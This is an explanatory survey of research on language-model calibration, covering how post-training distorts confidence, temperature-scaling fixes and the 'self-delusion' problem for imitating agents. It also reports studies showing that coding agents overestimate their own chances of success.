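Real reward models can make calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

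### The same model before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. On part of MMLU, calibration error was 0.007 for the base version of GPT-4 and 0.074 for the post-trained version. Both figures come from the probabilities of all four answer letters, so the error for the top letter alone is probably about twice as large, or roughly 0.15 for the post-trained version.

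Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the same comparison for six recent open models. The base versions were fairly well calibrated on answer letters. They tested each post-trained model with its chat template, the markers that label text as the user's or the assistant's. The table gives the values before and after post-training.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, answer letters | ECE, P(True) | ECE, stated percentage |
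|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.066 → 0.167 | 0.191 → 0.233 | 0.348 → 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.057 → 0.109 | 0.027 → 0.113 | 0.173 → 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.043 → 0.242 | 0.164 → 0.214 | 0.454 → 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.040 → 0.137 | 0.133 → 0.194 | 0.404 → 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.062 → 0.421 | 0.021 → 0.655 | 0.456 → 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.103 → 0.245 | 0.043 → 0.318 | 0.521 → 0.677 |

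Accuracy rose in all six models, and all three kinds of confidence became less calibrated. The Brier score on answer letters also got worse in every model, although higher accuracy would normally improve it.

The last two columns look especially bad partly because the models had to give a confidence for each of the four options, three of which are wrong. A model that called every option true would have an ECE of 0.75, and the smaller Gemma model comes close. People usually ask about the answer a model has chosen, which is right more often than one time in four.

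Most of the calibration error that post-training adds comes from changes to the model's parameters, so it would remain if users avoided the chat format. When the post-trained models were given the same plain prompt as the base models, their ECE on letters was on average 0.131 higher. The chat template, which might distort the letter probabilities because chat models often begin with words such as "Certainly", added only another 0.027.

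Models that also read images seem to be an exception. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL before and after fine-tuning on several sets of questions about pictures. Calibration got worse on some sets but improved on more. However, LLaVA is built on Vicuna, a language model already fine-tuned on conversations, so its "before" version wasn't a base model in the sense used here. The fine-tuning was also supervised, so it still used log loss.

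### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict example responses token by token. The calibration argument should therefore still apply, but to questions and answers like those in the examples instead of text in general.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with only supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Semantic confidence was significantly miscalibrated in the DPO version and better calibrated in the other two. The GPT-4 comparison is less informative because it covers only the model before and after post-training, so it can't show which stage made calibration worse.

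This is still only one lineage, and other evidence suggests that the supervised stage contributes more to miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes. The two findings can be reconciled, because supervised fine-tuning can preserve calibration but doesn't guarantee it. Log loss favours calibration on new text only while the loss on new text keeps falling. Fine-tuning sets are small, and a model that sees the same examples many times can become overconfident, as the old image classifiers did. Example answers written by a stronger model may also teach a weaker one to give definite answers to questions it can't answer.

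Many of the post-trained models in Nakkiran and colleagues' wider set were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. But when the models reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2. This makes sense if post-training concentrates a model's answers without removing the variation that step-by-step reasoning causes. The most common answer is nearly always right on easy problems, so some variation is enough to make the confidence too low, but that answer is often wrong on hard problems, where the same confidence may be too high.

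Post-training includes very different procedures, so it does not necessarily make calibration worse. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, reasoning models, which are also post-trained, stated their confidence with better calibration than ordinary chat models did.

### Does post-training also hurt discrimination?

If post-training only inflated confidence scores, it would preserve the ranking of answers by confidence. Cox and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They sampled twelve answers per question, either all from one wording or divided among several paraphrases, and used AUROC to measure how well variation among the answers predicted errors.

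| Samples | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve from one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Two from each of six wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

The chat model's answers were less informative about its errors than the base model's. Paraphrasing the questions closed about half of this gap but barely changed the base model's results, which suggests that the chat model depends more on how a question is worded. With two wordings and six samples per wording, differences between wordings accounted for 38% of the variation in the chat model's TriviaQA answers and 34% in the base model's. If wording made no difference, the share would be about 17%.

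Cox and colleagues interpret this as a sign that post-training makes a model overfit to particular phrasings. Part of the gap could also come from their sampling temperature of 0.6 for both models, which further concentrates the answers of a chat model that post-training may already have made too certain. If all twelve samples agree on most questions, those questions get the same confidence score and the AUROC falls, even if the underlying probabilities still contain useful information. Repeating the test at higher temperatures, or reading the probabilities directly, would separate the two explanations.

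### Repairing the probabilities with a temperature

The idealised calculation implies that post-training raises the odds of an answer to a fixed power. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so a temperature of $1 + 1/\beta$ would undo the change exactly. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly but keeps the options in the same order, so the model's top choice and accuracy don't change.

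In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained from one of its base models by reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless. The model's probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but applying a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations. This temperature turns a probability of 95% on one of two options into about 76%. The fix would have been much less useful if each evaluation had needed its own temperature, because one would need labelled answers for every new kind of question.

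Kadavath and colleagues mention similar evidence from tests of gender bias, where models trained with reinforcement learning scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. Cao and colleagues similarly found that instruction tuning affects entropy much as lowering the temperature does. However, Kadavath and colleagues describe their test as a quick experiment, and they warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

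Temperature scaling still works fairly well on newer models. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature for each of three post-trained models using the correct answers to MMLU questions. This reduced the ECE from 0.108 to 0.015 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.167 to 0.023 for Qwen2.5 14B, and from 0.238 to 0.052 for Gemma 3 27B. Rescaling the logits therefore removed most of the calibration error on answer letters. But the temperatures were fitted and tested on the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show that a single temperature would work for many kinds of question, as one seemed to in 2022.

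### Using the base model as a calibrator

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers, but if the base model is well calibrated, its probabilities can be used instead. An earlier method called DACA, by some of the same researchers, chooses the temperature that best matches the post-trained model's probabilities to the base model's on unlabelled questions. It uses only questions where the two models choose the same answer, because matching on the others can make the post-trained model underconfident. For example, if post-training has taught a model that the answer is B, but the base model favours A and gives B 20%, matching would pull the post-trained model's confidence in B down towards 20%.

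Luo and colleagues also wanted to use the questions where the models disagree. A transformer processes its input through a stack of layers, and they converted the state of each layer into provisional probabilities for the answer letters, for both the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When the two versions chose the same answer, their provisional probabilities stayed close through most of the layers, but the post-trained version ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, the probabilities diverged sharply at a middle layer.

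So post-training sometimes changes the answer and sometimes only inflates the confidence in it. Luo and colleagues' method, Dual-Align, treats the two cases differently:

- When the layers stay close, it mainly matches the final probabilities of the two models, as DACA does.
- When they split, it gives more weight to matching how evenly the support for the chosen answer is spread over the layers after the split. In post-trained models, very high confidence tended to go with support concentrated in a few layers.

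The result is still a single temperature, so the base model is no longer needed once that temperature has been chosen. The table gives the ECE on MMLU.

| Post-trained model | Unadjusted | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted to right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

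Dual-Align did almost as well as the fitted temperature on two of the models, although it didn't use any correct answers. A second table in the paper gives a different unadjusted error for the Qwen model, 0.238, which is exactly Gemma's value and is probably a copying mistake.

The method works only as well as the base model is calibrated on the questions at hand. For free-form answers, Luo and colleagues had the model write an answer and then adjusted its P(True). This reduced the error on TruthfulQA, but base models' P(True) isn't reliably calibrated, so it is a weaker reference than the probabilities they give to answer letters. The method also needs the internal states of both models, which developers have but customers of a closed model usually don't.

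### Asking the model how sure it is

A practical alternative for chatbot users is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. This would make sense if post-training distorts the probabilities but leaves the model able to express in words some of its information about its own reliability.

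More recent results are less favourable to stated confidence. Luo and colleagues tested it as a baseline on MMLU. Its ECE was lower than that of the unadjusted token probabilities for Qwen2.5 14B (0.153 against 0.167) and Gemma 3 27B (0.184 against 0.238), but higher for Llama 3.1 8B (0.132 against 0.108). For all three models, it was much worse calibrated than token probabilities with a suitable temperature. Stated confidence may therefore have looked good in 2023 partly because it was compared with poorly calibrated token probabilities.

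### More confident in its own answers

When a chatbot states its confidence in an answer, the answer is usually in its own earlier message. Kadavath and colleagues noted that language models have no explicit way of telling text they wrote from text someone else supplied. A chat template labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this label affects confidence. They showed the six post-trained models the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the assistant's message and once with it in the user's, and asked each time how likely the answer was to be correct.

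Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the assistant's own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The pattern also held for school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. In GPT-5.2, a closed model, confidence rose by 8 to 22 points.

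The four options of an MMLU question are mutually exclusive, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the assistant's answers, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they appeared as the user's answers, the total still ranged from 135% to 243%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias, and suggest that the model trusts an answer because it would have given a different one if it had been unsure. But their MMLU test placed every option in the assistant's message, including options the model would never have chosen, so it measures the effect of the assistant label rather than of having written the answer. Another explanation is that, in post-training conversations, an assistant asked about its previous answer usually stands by it, and the answer is usually good. A model that learned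 this pattern would sound confident about anything in the assistant's message.

Copying the answer into a new user message before asking for a confidence reduced overconfidence without retraining, and sometimes made the post-trained models about as well calibrated as their base versions. But it mainly lowers confidence overall. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no clear difference between right and wrong answers in how confidence varied with the role label, so the model may not be any better at telling them apart.

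### Where does the overconfidence come from?

Nearly all deployed chatbots and agents are post-trained, so overconfidence in one of them is not by itself evidence that training on log loss caused the problem. Checking this requires testing the base model on the same questions, with the same kind of confidence and the same sampling temperature. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex overestimated how many programming tasks it had solved, but the error may come from pretraining, post-training or the difficulty of the judgement itself.

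Outsiders usually can't make the comparison for the most capable models because developers rarely release the base versions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the GPT-4 report as a notable exception whose example later releases didn't follow. Developers could make the comparison themselves on the benchmarks they already use.

Where base and post-trained models can be compared, the effect of post-training depends on which kind of confidence is measured. For the probabilities assigned to answer letters, the base models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study had low calibration errors, and post-training accounts for most of the final error in every pair except the larger Llama model, where it accounts for about half. For stated percentages, five of the six base models already had more than half the error of their post-trained versions. The usual post-training rewards do no more than pretraining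 to make stated percentages accurate, unless developers design them to score confidence.

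## Why does the probability of an action not say whether it will succeed?

When an agent gives a shell command a high probability, it is tempting to read this as confidence that the command will work. But these are two different quantities. Let $h$ be the history so far (the task, earlier actions and their results), $a$ the next action, and $Y$ the final outcome, which is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails:

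$$\pi(a \mid h) = P(\text{the next action is } a \mid h), \qquad s(h, a) = P(Y = 1 \mid h, a).$$

The agent samples its actions from $\pi$, but a user deciding whether to let it continue needs to know $s$.

Log loss fits $\pi$ to what the people who wrote the training text did in similar situations. Suppose that when a web server stops responding, 70% of them restart it, which fixes the problem 20% of the time. The other 30% read the error log first and fix the problem 60% of the time. A calibrated model gives restarting a probability of 70%, which correctly forecasts the text, even though restarting is less likely to work than reading the log first. An action that works can also have a low probability. If a bug has 100 equally common fixes that all work, each has a probability of only 1%.

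This difference is hard to see with quiz questions because the text that follows a question is usually the correct answer. The text that follows an action is more likely to be the output of a command or another action than the outcome. The outcome may come much later or not at all, and a model trained with log loss learns about success only where the text records it.

People also record some outcomes more often than others. Suppose a repair works 30% of the time, and people write up half of their successes but only a tenth of their failures. Out of 100 attempts, the text contains 15 successes and 7 failures. A model calibrated on this text would give the repair a 68% chance of working.

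### Observing an action and choosing one

Accurate records of every outcome wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, to explain why.

Suppose the training text consists of records of experts who know which of two doors hides a prize and always open that door. Each door hides the prize half the time. The records show which door the expert opened and what was behind it, but not how the expert knew. The best possible model of this text gives each door a 50% probability of being the one the expert opens. Once the expert's choice is in the text, the model predicts a prize with a probability of 100%.

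Now the model has to choose a door itself. It samples "left" or "right" with equal probability. It then treats its choice as if an expert had made it and again predicts a prize with 100% probability, although it wins only half the time.

| Prediction | Model's probability | Frequency in the training text | Frequency when the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left door is opened | 50% | 50% | 50% |
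| The opened door hides the prize | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Every token prediction is calibrated on the training text, and no model could have a lower log loss there. The error arises because an expert's choice of "left" is evidence that the prize is on the left, whereas the model's own choice is a coin flip and no evidence at all. With $\theta$ as the door that hides the prize, the two calculations are

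$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1,$$

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

$\text{do}(a)$ comes from causal inference and means that someone set the action from outside, without using the hidden information. The two lines differ only in whether the action changes the probabilities for where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting mistake a self-delusion.

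Half of the training records here contain the same choice the model has just made, so this problem differs from that of a model continuing from its own mistakes, which are rare in human text. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind would help.

They also describe how this could happen in a language model. A model asked about a research paper might guess that the author is "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model then continues as if the name were established.

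### Repeated choices

A model can assign a higher probability to an action each time it repeats it, even if the action keeps failing. Ortega and colleagues simulate a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Experts choose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model built from these probabilities has to imitate the experts without being told which machine is best.

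Each machine starts with a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and gets nothing. If it treats its choice as an expert's, the relative weights are 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for machine 3 and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for each of the others. Machine 3's chance of being the best rises to 33%, even though it just paid nothing. If the model ignores its own choice and learns only from the result, the chance falls to 7.7%.

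In two of the three simulated runs where the model treated its own choices as evidence, it got stuck on a bad machine. In one of those two, it chose that machine 19 times out of 20 and received five payouts in total. In all three runs where it learned only from results, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

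The problem disappears if the model can see whatever the experts relied on. If a note in the prompt gives the location of the prize, the choice of door adds no information about where the prize is, so it doesn't matter who chose the door. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small whenever the observations are informative enough.

A coding agent may or may not have the evidence that a developer used to write a fix. If the developer worked out the fix from the code and the error message, an agent with the same files has the same evidence. But if the developer asked a colleague how the system was meant to work, the published record shows only that the developer made the edit confidently and that it succeeded. An agent that guesses a similar edit could then mistake its guess for an informed edit.

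### A small experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on a padlock with 15 two-way switches. The correct settings for ten of the switches were the same in every game, and the other five were chosen at random each time. They trained a small transformer on the games of experts who knew the whole code, so the training text never showed anyone guessing wrong. The model could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the other five.

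The model's forecast of whether the lock would open had a KL divergence of 1.39 from the true probabilities. Fine-tuning the model on its own games, with each game marked as a failure if the model hadn't found the code, reduced the divergence to 0.18. The model's accuracy at finding the code hardly changed (16.3% before and 17.1% after), so the fine-tuning mainly corrected the forecast.

The correct outcome labels are essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's output to the web text used for later training without them will confirm the model's delusions. Douglas and colleagues' games included the true results, which gave the model evidence about how often its own guesses succeed.

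Training on other people's actions can also make a model underestimate an action's chance of success. In another of Douglas and colleagues' examples, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If the training text comes from players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win.

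Now suppose the model imitates winning players. If it starts with a diamond, it will always choose two more, because every winner who started that way did. Its true chance of winning is then 100%, but players in the training text who start with a diamond win only 25% of the time. In both this game and the door example, the model's forecast describes the people in the text, so it is too high when they do better than the model and too low when they do worse. This theory therefore doesn't imply that agents must be overconfident.

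### Do action probabilities predict success in practice?

An action's probability could still be a useful warning sign, even though it isn't a probability of success. If a model spreads its probability over many commands, it may be in a situation unlike those in its training data and more likely to fail.

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tested this on agents that write Python code to use tools. They computed confidence from the average log probability of the tokens, either in the agent's last step or over the whole run, and compared it with the confidence the agent stated. The table gives their results on SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and HLE (very hard expert questions). A language model graded the answers and agreed with human experts on 90–95% of those the experts checked.

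| Confidence | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | ECE, GPQA | AUROC, GPQA | ECE, HLE | AUROC, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| Token probabilities, whole run | 0.110 | 0.692 | 0.414 | 0.649 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
| Calibrator trained on 48 features of the run | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

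Token probabilities ranked successes above failures somewhat better than chance, but they were far off as estimates of the probability of success on the two harder sets. Fitting a temperature reduced the error on HLE only to about 0.43.

The last row is for a simple statistical model trained on runs with known outcomes. Its 48 features describe, for example, how the token probabilities change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, and their values at the start and end of the run. This model was much better calibrated, but its AUROC on HLE was still only 0.644, so most of its calibration improvement on HLE must come from learning that the agents usually fail.

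*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) shows the difference between calibration and discrimination even more clearly. For an agent built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, recalibrated token probabilities on Python tasks were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.021, but nearly useless for telling which attempts had worked, with an AUROC of 0.555. A method that uses the model's internal representations reached an AUROC of 0.711 on the same tasks, and more than 0.8 on database queries and shell commands. So the model's internal state held more information about success than its token probabilities did.

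Training can reverse the relationship between a model's certainty about its tokens and its success. Hathidara tested a 7-billion-parameter chat model in two kinds of text-based game and a simulated online shop. Before further training, low entropy in the model's tokens predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Reinforcement learning then made the token probabilities much more concentrated. In one of the games and the shop, the AUROC of the entropy signal fell to 0.40 and 0.43 respectively, below the chance level of 0.5. The model therefore tended to be more certain of its tokens in attempts that failed than in those that succeeded.

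The probability a reasoning model gives to an action also rises as it settles on that action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a post-trained model, in a text-based maze in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose one of four directions. The direction it finally took had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter.

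Across all interruptions, the model's preferred direction was among the best available moves 76.7% of the time. This figure doesn't test calibration, because it covers all of the reasoning and a good move doesn't guarantee reaching the goal. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to move into it. A model can therefore assign a high probability to an action even though it correctly answers elsewhere that the action won't work.

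### Asking agents for a success estimate

One can instead ask an agent directly how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 real programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, which could read the project's files but couldn't run any code, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

After the work, this reviewer saw the proposed code change and estimated the probability that it was correct. In a variant, the reviewer first had to look for bugs. The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues give them.

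| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Overestimate before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overestimate after looking for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
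| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |
| ECE after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Every Brier score was above 0.25, so always answering 50% would have scored better. Agreement between the models did not help either. Before starting the tasks, all three made the same forecast of success or failure on 87% of them, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

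The evidence on discrimination is weaker. Nearly all the AUROC intervals include 0.5, so with 100 tasks we can't tell whether most of these estimates rank tasks better than chance. For all three models, the AUROC was higher for estimates made before the work than for an ordinary review afterwards, even though the earlier estimates were based on less information, but the differences are small and not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking change makes the reviewer more confident. In one case, the estimate before the work was 45% because the agent might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. The reviewer raised it to 82% after seeing the finished change, which failed.

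Looking for bugs improved calibration in all three models. In GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates by nearly the same amount on failed attempts (12 points) and successful ones (11 points), so it only made the estimates lower overall. Rescaling the ordinary estimates using known outcomes worked much better, with an ECE of 0.01. In the other two models, the estimates fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, and 16 versus 8 for Claude). This would make the estimates better at distinguishing failures from successes, but neither difference is statistically significant.

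The reviewers could not run tests, which probably made their task harder than it would be for a typical coding agent. Success means passing the benchmark's own tests. If some of those tests are stricter than the task description, they add to the measured overconfidence.

### Confidence during the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether agents get better at predicting their own success as they work. They used ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real programming problems. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one it estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed.

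All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and their estimates on tasks they went on to fail slowly caught up. AUROC therefore improved in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Models with extra reasoning did no better than the others.

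Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in average confidence. When a separate agent reviewed Claude Opus 4.5's unfinished attempts, its mean estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, below the true success rate of 27%. The estimates fell similarly for successful and failed attempts, so the drop did little to show which attempts would succeed.

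The difference may come from who gives the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent partway through its own run, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked an outside reviewer to look for signs of confusion. Post-trained models also tend to be more confident in answers labelled as their own. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate this cause. In a smaller test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both gave higher estimates to GPT-5.2-Codex's changes than to Gemini's. Both models were overconfident about both sets of changes, so favouring their own work can't explain the whole gap.

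Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the stated estimates affected behaviour. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to write a short program, and chose them so that the model could fulfil half. The model could decline a contract, but if it accepted, a successful program earned a dollar and a failed one cost a dollar. The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their stated estimates, but those estimates were too high.

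Even after seeing their earlier failures, all the models kept estimating an average success rate above 50%. Some, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. The stated estimates therefore had some connection to the models' decisions, but this doesn't prove that they express a single inner confidence guiding everything a model does.

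### Later models

Results from the second half of 2026 are more varied. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three open models to estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. Each model was then run 32 times on every task to compare its estimates with its measured success rates. The results on the easier of the paper's two benchmarks were as follows.

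| Model | Measured success rate | Overestimate | Implied mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 86% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 80% |

The success rates differ by 31 points, but the implied estimates differ by only about 9. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on terminal tasks, is less overconfident mainly because it solves more tasks. On the harder benchmark, all three models' estimates fell, but by less than their success rates did.

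A model's estimate of its chance of success can reflect how hard the task is without reflecting the model's own ability. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. We would expect this if Qwen3.5-9B were forecasting how a typical competent programmer would do. This doesn't always happen. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times.

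*AgentTime* (2026) tested more capable models on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark with hidden tests. The models predicted their own scores, not their probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, and their predictions had little correlation with their actual scores on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, predicting in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. It predicted 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. The last two models made their predictions in response to a separate message, so the comparison with the older pair isn't exact, but Claude Opus 5's results show that overconfidence isn't inevitable.

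Some agents can also rank their attempts fairly well. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), four models stated their confidence after finishing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, it averaged 0.72. These results are much better than those in Kaddour and colleagues' study, possibly because a finished run contains error messages and test results that someone reviewing only the code doesn't see. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was useful for ranking, but it was consistently higher than the observed success rate.

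### Did log loss cause the overconfidence?

These studies don't show that log loss caused the gap between estimated and actual success. All of the agents were post-trained, and nearly all of the estimates were written numbers, which are inaccurate even in base models.

Most of the overconfidence was there before the model had taken any action, so it can't have come from the model mistaking its own action for an expert's. It could still come from a related mistake: the model may be predicting an expert's success instead of its own. In the door example, a model asked in advance would also predict a prize with 100% probability, because the experts in its training text always find one.

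The Claude Sonnet models' rising confidence is closer to what happened with the slot machines, where each choice made the model more confident. But their confidence would also rise if post-training had taught them to stand by their own work, or if they judged progress by how much they had done.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to test a base model on records of complete attempts, some written by people and some by the model. The human records would need to include failures as well as successes. Each record would stop just before the test result, and the researchers would compare the probability the model assigns to "passed" with the actual result, so the model would not have to state a percentage.

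The solved examples in the prompt would have to be the same for both kinds of record, and all written by people. Examples of the model's own attempts with their true results could correct the very error the test is looking for, much as fine-tuning did in the padlock game. The main possible results would point to different causes:

| On human attempts | On the model's own attempts | Likely explanation |
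|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Overconfident | The model treats its own actions as if an informed person had chosen them |
| Overconfident | About equally overconfident | Pretraining didn't produce calibrated forecasts of success, perhaps because people write up successes more often |
| Calibrated | Calibrated | The overconfidence of deployed agents comes from post-training or from asking for a number |

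The first result could also occur if the model's own attempts were unfamiliar to it. Adding to the prompt the information that the human authors had relied on would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model was overconfident because it treated guesses as informed choices, its overconfidence should shrink once it no longer had to guess. Running the post-trained version on the same records would then show how much of the remaining error post-training adds. Douglas and colleagues' padlock game is a small version of this experiment, and they name full-scale language models as the next step.

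## Can calibration about claims and actions be trained directly?

Log loss calibrates next-token predictions because it is a proper scoring rule and the next token is the event it scores. To get calibrated probabilities that a claim is true or an action will succeed, a developer can apply a proper scoring rule to those outcomes instead. The model gives a confidence, a person or program checks whether the answer was right or the task succeeded, and training favours confidences that score well against the result. This requires a label for the outcome of every training case.

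Let $c$ be the model's confidence and $Y$ the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let $p$ be the true probability of success given what the model has to go on. The Brier reward is $1 - (c - Y)^2$, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[1 - (c - Y)^2\bigr] = 1 - p(1 - c)^2 - (1 - p)c^2 = 1 - p(1 - p) - (c - p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, so the best confidence is $c = p$. The logarithmic reward, $\log c$ after a success and $\log(1 - c)$ after a failure, has the same optimum. The table compares both rewards with an improper one, $1 - |c - Y|$, for a true probability of 0.7.

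| Confidence | Expected Brier reward | Expected log reward | Expected improper reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The Brier reward is between 0 and 1, but the log reward has no lower limit, so one failure after a confidence of 100% outweighs any number of good forecasts. Developers can cap this penalty by limiting the confidence to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%.

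### Predicting which questions a model can answer

Kadavath and colleagues used log loss to train a language model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it will answer a given question correctly. They added an output that gives this probability at the last token of the question, and fine-tuned the whole model with it. If 20 of the 30 sampled answers to a question were right, the training data contained 20 copies of that question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The log loss on those copies is lowest when the predicted probability is two thirds.

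The table shows how a 52-billion-parameter model did after training on TriviaQA alone, and after training on the first four sets together.

| Questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four sets | Brier score, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (missing words) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
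| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

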